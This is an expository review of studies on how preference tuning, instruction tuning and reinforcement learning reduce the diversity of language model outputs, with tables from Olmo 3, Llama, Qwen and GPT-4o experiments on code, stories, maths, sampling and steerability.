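Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure "effective semantic diversity", the diversity among outputs good enough to use. For code, they took 108 competition problems and removed the task, leaving a description of the input, an example and an empty function. A model could write any program that handled such input. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input,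 and two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched.

In its simplest form, the score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32. Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and a preference-trained model writes 28, of which 14 are different. The base model scores 0.25. The preference-trained model scores 0.44, even though half of its valid programs are duplicates.

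Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning scored 1.29 standard deviations higher than their base models on effective diversity, but 2.29 lower on an embedding measure that ignores quality. Among valid programs, they produced more duplicates than models that had only been through SFT, but they wrote so many more valid programs that their effective diversity was still higher. Results were similar for 100 story prompts, where a language model judged quality and similarity.

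The code comparisons use a version of the score based on pairs of programs. As printed, its formula counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a set of 16 broken programs and 16 copies of one working program would score 0.52, while 32 copies of the working program would score 0. The formula for stories avoids this by multiplying each difference by the quality of both stories, so the story results are the safer evidence.

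The prompt can determine which model produces the greatest variety of valid outputs. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) drew 100 outputs from each model on 22 tasks where a program could check validity, and counted the different valid ones. The table gives averages over three model families.

| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After spectrum tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
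| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When the base models were given only a description of what to write, fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid, so the instruction-tuned models did better. Three examples were enough to show the base models what to write, and they then produced about twice as many different valid outputs as the instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning had made the models better at interpreting a request but had also reduced the variety of valid answers they gave.

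Spectrum tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues propose, did best with all three prompts. It fine-tunes a base model on sequences of many outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers or repeated draws from a random process. Its success suggests that a model can learn to follow a description without losing so much variety, at least for fairly short outputs.

### Several answers combined into one

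A model's answers to the same question can also become less varied because each answer contains more. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compares Llama 2 7B with its chat version on open-ended questions, including 434 short questions about disputed topics. Each model answered each question five times. In the table, overlap is the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common, and helpfulness is GPT-4's rating from 1 to 5.

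| Model | Helpfulness | Overlap between answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Base, with example answers in the prompt | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |

The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides and gave much the same answer each time. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

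To check whether anything useful had disappeared, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat model's answer covered the information in each of five base model answers. The base answers with the most information missing from the chat answer tended to be the least helpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and the merging of answers explain most of the apparent loss.

They also prompted the base model to imitate the chat model. The most effective prompt contained three of the chat model's answers to other questions and a summary of its answer to the current one. With this prompt, on one of their two question sets, the closest of five base answers resembled the chat model's answer about as much as the chat model's own answers resembled one another (0.33 against 0.34). This supports their view that alignment selects from what the base model could already write, although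 the summary gave the base model much of the answer's content.

Their argument is convincing for questions that one long answer can cover, but it doesn't extend to stories or programs, which nobody can merge this way. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, they also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. The middle row of the table suggests that some of the narrowing was unnecessary. With example answers in the prompt, the base model achieved 70% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness with only about a third of its increase in overlap.

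### Diversity at each stage of Olmo 3's training

The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 of its models, all with 7 billion parameters. Apart from the base model, these belong to three lines of training:

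- Think models learn to reason step by step before answering. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards follow.
- Instruct models answer directly. They start from the Think checkpoint after SFT, go through SFT again on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, and then go through DPO and reinforcement learning.
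- RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six of them, trained with different rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues used 15 tasks: three on summarisation, three on code, four on reasoning and factual questions, two on following instructions, one on story writing, and two meant to test whether a model imposes a single perspective. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the reasoning text and measured the diversity of the final answers with embedding distance, EAD, a contradiction score and the Vendi Score. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

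| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. By the Vendi Score, 16 answers from the base model were as varied as 3.4 completely different answers, while 16 from either final model were as varied as about 1.8.

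DPO removed far more diversity from the Instruct line than from the Think line, probably because SFT on outputs from only two models had left little diversity in the Think line to remove. Retraining on broader data restored a median of 40% of the diversity that SFT had removed. Karouzos and colleagues therefore emphasize the choice of data over the training method. Their evidence is observational, since the two datasets differ in many ways besides the number of sources.

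Wording often became more varied as meaning became less varied. EAD rose on ten of the 15 tasks. In stories, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the trained models express the same content in many different words. Part of the rise may also come from repetition in the base model's outputs, since repeated phrases lower EAD. Base models tend to fall into loops at low temperatures, and outputs could run to 32,768 tokens.

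They also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing, by making the Think models answer directly. They report that diversity did not recover on any task. Most of their per-task figures support this, but the summarisation figures do not. On summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose sharply on two sets of news articles. The quality of the news summaries fell, however, so the regained variety may come mostly from bad summaries.

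Post-training greatly improved quality. A judge model chose the base model's news summaries over the reference summaries 26% to 48% of the time, and it chose the final Think and Instruct models' summaries over the references 83% to 95% of the time. It chose both final models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 56% in the base model to 93% in the Think model. RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity, but they reached only 50% to 61% on GSM8K, and their stories did no better than the base model's.

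### Diversity among correct answers

A program can check the answers to six of the tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues could separate the two kinds of loss. They calculated the embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones if there were at least two. If the distance falls from 0.35 to 0.15 among all answers and from 0.30 to 0.15 among correct ones, then 0.15 of the 0.20 drop, or 75%, remains when the wrong answers are excluded.

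| Task | Requirement for a correct answer | Share of the drop that persists |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 83.4% |
| Three sets of maths problems | Right final answer | 57–64% |
| MBPP | Program passes tests | 38% |
| HumanEval | Program passes tests | Under 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that each side of the debate is partly right, and that how much depends on the task. The percentages also depend on how thoroughly the test checks correctness. An essay can meet IFEval's word limit and still be nonsense, so some of the 83.4% may be quality control that the test couldn't detect.

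For code, the percentages may be too low because the embedding model was built for English sentences and can miss differences in how programs work. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs, the average distance was 0.53 for the Think model on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. These are different tests, but the gap suggests that more than a tenth of the narrowing on HumanEval is real. The filter could also hide some narrowing on any task, because the base model has two correct answers mostly on easier problems, where solutions tend to be alike.

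On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers varied little to begin with. It averaged 8.5 correct answers per problem, with a Vendi Score of 1.7, while the final models averaged about 15, with scores of 1.3 to 1.6. More samples tend to raise the score, so the true gap is somewhat larger.

### Voting among several answers

Majority voting is a common way to get better results from a model without retraining it. The user samples several answers and keeps the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised accuracy by 24 points for the base model, 22 to 26 points for the RL-Zero models and 0.4 points for the final Think model.

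Voting improves accuracy when a model's errors vary from sample to sample. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer usually wins the vote. A model that always gives the same answer to a problem, and is right on 40% of problems, still scores 40% with voting.

The GSM8K figures exaggerate the harm from narrowing, because the Think model had little room to improve. Each model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 94% to 97% of the problems, so the Think model, at 93%, could gain at most 4 points. Even with voting, the base model reached only about 80%. A fairer comparison uses models with equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model each solved about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points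 from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

Voting can also make results worse. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, it lowered the accuracy of every model, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Finding rare solutions

If a program can check each answer, one success is enough, so pass@k is the relevant measure. On HumanEval, the final Think model passed more often than the Instruct model with a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but less often with 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute this reversal to collapsed outputs, although the Instruct model's outputs were less varied on this test, as measured by embedding distance.

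In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems, rewarding correct answers. The model made eight attempts at each problem in each of about 20 passes. They measured pass@k with up to 256 attempts. The table compares the base model with models trained by two methods. REINFORCE, a standard method, trains on every problem. Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which the paper proposes, drops problems that the model already solves.

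| Test | Base, 1 attempt | BBG, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | REINFORCE, 256 attempts | BBG, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

In all four tests, REINFORCE raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@256. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so its drop in pass@256 amounts to one problem.

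If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 1/8 per attempt, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on the methods it already uses most, which makes solutions to other problems rarer. If the chance of solving a hard problem falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, single-attempt accuracy drops by less than one percentage point, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%.

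Chen and colleagues show that a decline in pass@k can hide gains, though some researchers have taken such declines as a sign that this kind of training teaches a model nothing new. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When Chen's team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

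Much of the loss looks avoidable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes of ordinary training, average single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all the benefit. These results come from one training set and one 7-billion-parameter model, and with 256 attempts a few correct answers will be lucky guesses.

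### Sampling in stated proportions

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answer. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

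To test whether training causes this, they compared base and instruction-tuned models on five target distributions. They measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and observed proportions. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, answering A every time gives an error of 0.30.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
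| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were poor at this too, and all three failed on the two harder targets with five options. In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Not all further training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had trained further on code, without instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17.

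GPT-4o still had the underlying knowledge. When Jang and colleagues asked it to list the probabilities, its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it had to give one answer per call. A program can therefore request the probabilities once and sample from them itself, much as in verbalized sampling.

The workaround is less useful to researchers who simulate surveys by having a model answer as many different people, because it produces no individual answers. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it each survey question 50 times per person. For 57% of person-question pairs, the answer never changed. Combining the answers of 100 simulated people gave an error of 0.46 against real survey results, while asking the model directly for the overall distribution gave an error of 0.22.

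### Steering a model towards other views

A narrow model might still serve many users if it changed its answers on request. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether examples in the prompt are enough to produce that change. In one task, a model is given a person's answers to some World Values Survey questions and predicts that person's next answer. Across 76 comparisons with base models, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7, and most of the others showed no clear change. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, also with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

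The loss of accuracy is often small, but the probabilities can be far off. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after instruction tuning, while the average surprise of the person's real answer rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which is a rise in perplexity from 4.5 to 60. The instruction-tuned model assigned far too much probability to its predictions, and held-out perplexity penalises this overconfidence while accuracy ignores it. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose much less, from 4.8 to 5.8.

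Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used written instructions instead of examples. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options that reflect opposing cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then told each model to answer according to one side's values and, separately, the other's. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

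All three models were highly steerable at first but became less so during training. In Llama 3.1, steerability on new questions ended near zero, and the model had also stopped recognising which option matched the view it was supposed to adopt. A small amount of further training on recognition alone brought both abilities back to more than 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained preference. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the abilities more than erased them. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the recovery may partly reflect practice on a similar task.

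The multiple-choice test also makes the loss look more complete than it was. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still write arguments for it, though this ability declined with more training as well.

### Which tasks suffer from narrowing?

Narrowing is useful when a question has one right answer and the user will ask only once. Such a user benefits far more from the Olmo 3 Think model's accuracy on GSM8K than from the base model's wider range of wrong answers. In summarisation, diversity fell sharply, but this is usually harmless because most readers need only one good summary.

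Narrowing the range of outputs can, however, remove the rare correct solution when a model makes repeated attempts at a hard problem. The harm grows with the number of answers a user can sample and check. Narrowing also hurts brainstorming and the generation of training data, where a duplicate adds little, and simulations of people, where the proportions of different responses matter.

The effect of lost diversity is hardest to judge on contested questions. On PRISM, a set of conversations that often concern values, embedding distance fell by 78% in the Think line. The final Think model's answers still contradicted one another on balance, which could mean either that several views survived or that the model was inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show which perspectives disappeared. An answer that fairly presents several views, like those of Lake and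 colleagues' chat model, may serve a reader better than an answer that gives one view at random.

### Is safety training responsible?

Most of this evidence concerns post-training as a whole. The Olmo 3 stages teach reasoning, tool use and instruction following, and Karouzos and colleagues did not isolate the effect of any safety data. Llama 2 Chat had safety training, but it also learned to give long, helpful answers. Chen and colleagues found that rare solutions were lost after training only on mathematics, so narrowing can happen without safety training.

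Dierking and colleagues' experiment is closer to safety training in form, since it pushes a model towards one kind of answer and away from another. But both kinds were reasonable, whereas safety training mostly targets answers that developers want to remove. Detoxification is meant to remove the ability to write abuse on request, so losing that ability isn't a drawback in the way that losing the ability to argue for a flexible holiday is.

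Direct evidence about safety interventions comes mainly from the detoxification studies and is ambiguous. UniDetox reduced both diversity and MMLU accuracy, but at the lower learning rate, fine-tuning on plain GPT-2 text reduced accuracy by nearly as much. To measure the effect of safety training itself, researchers would have to post-train the same base model twice, once with the safety data and once without, and compare the variety of the two models' acceptable answers to harmless prompts. None of the studies described here did this.
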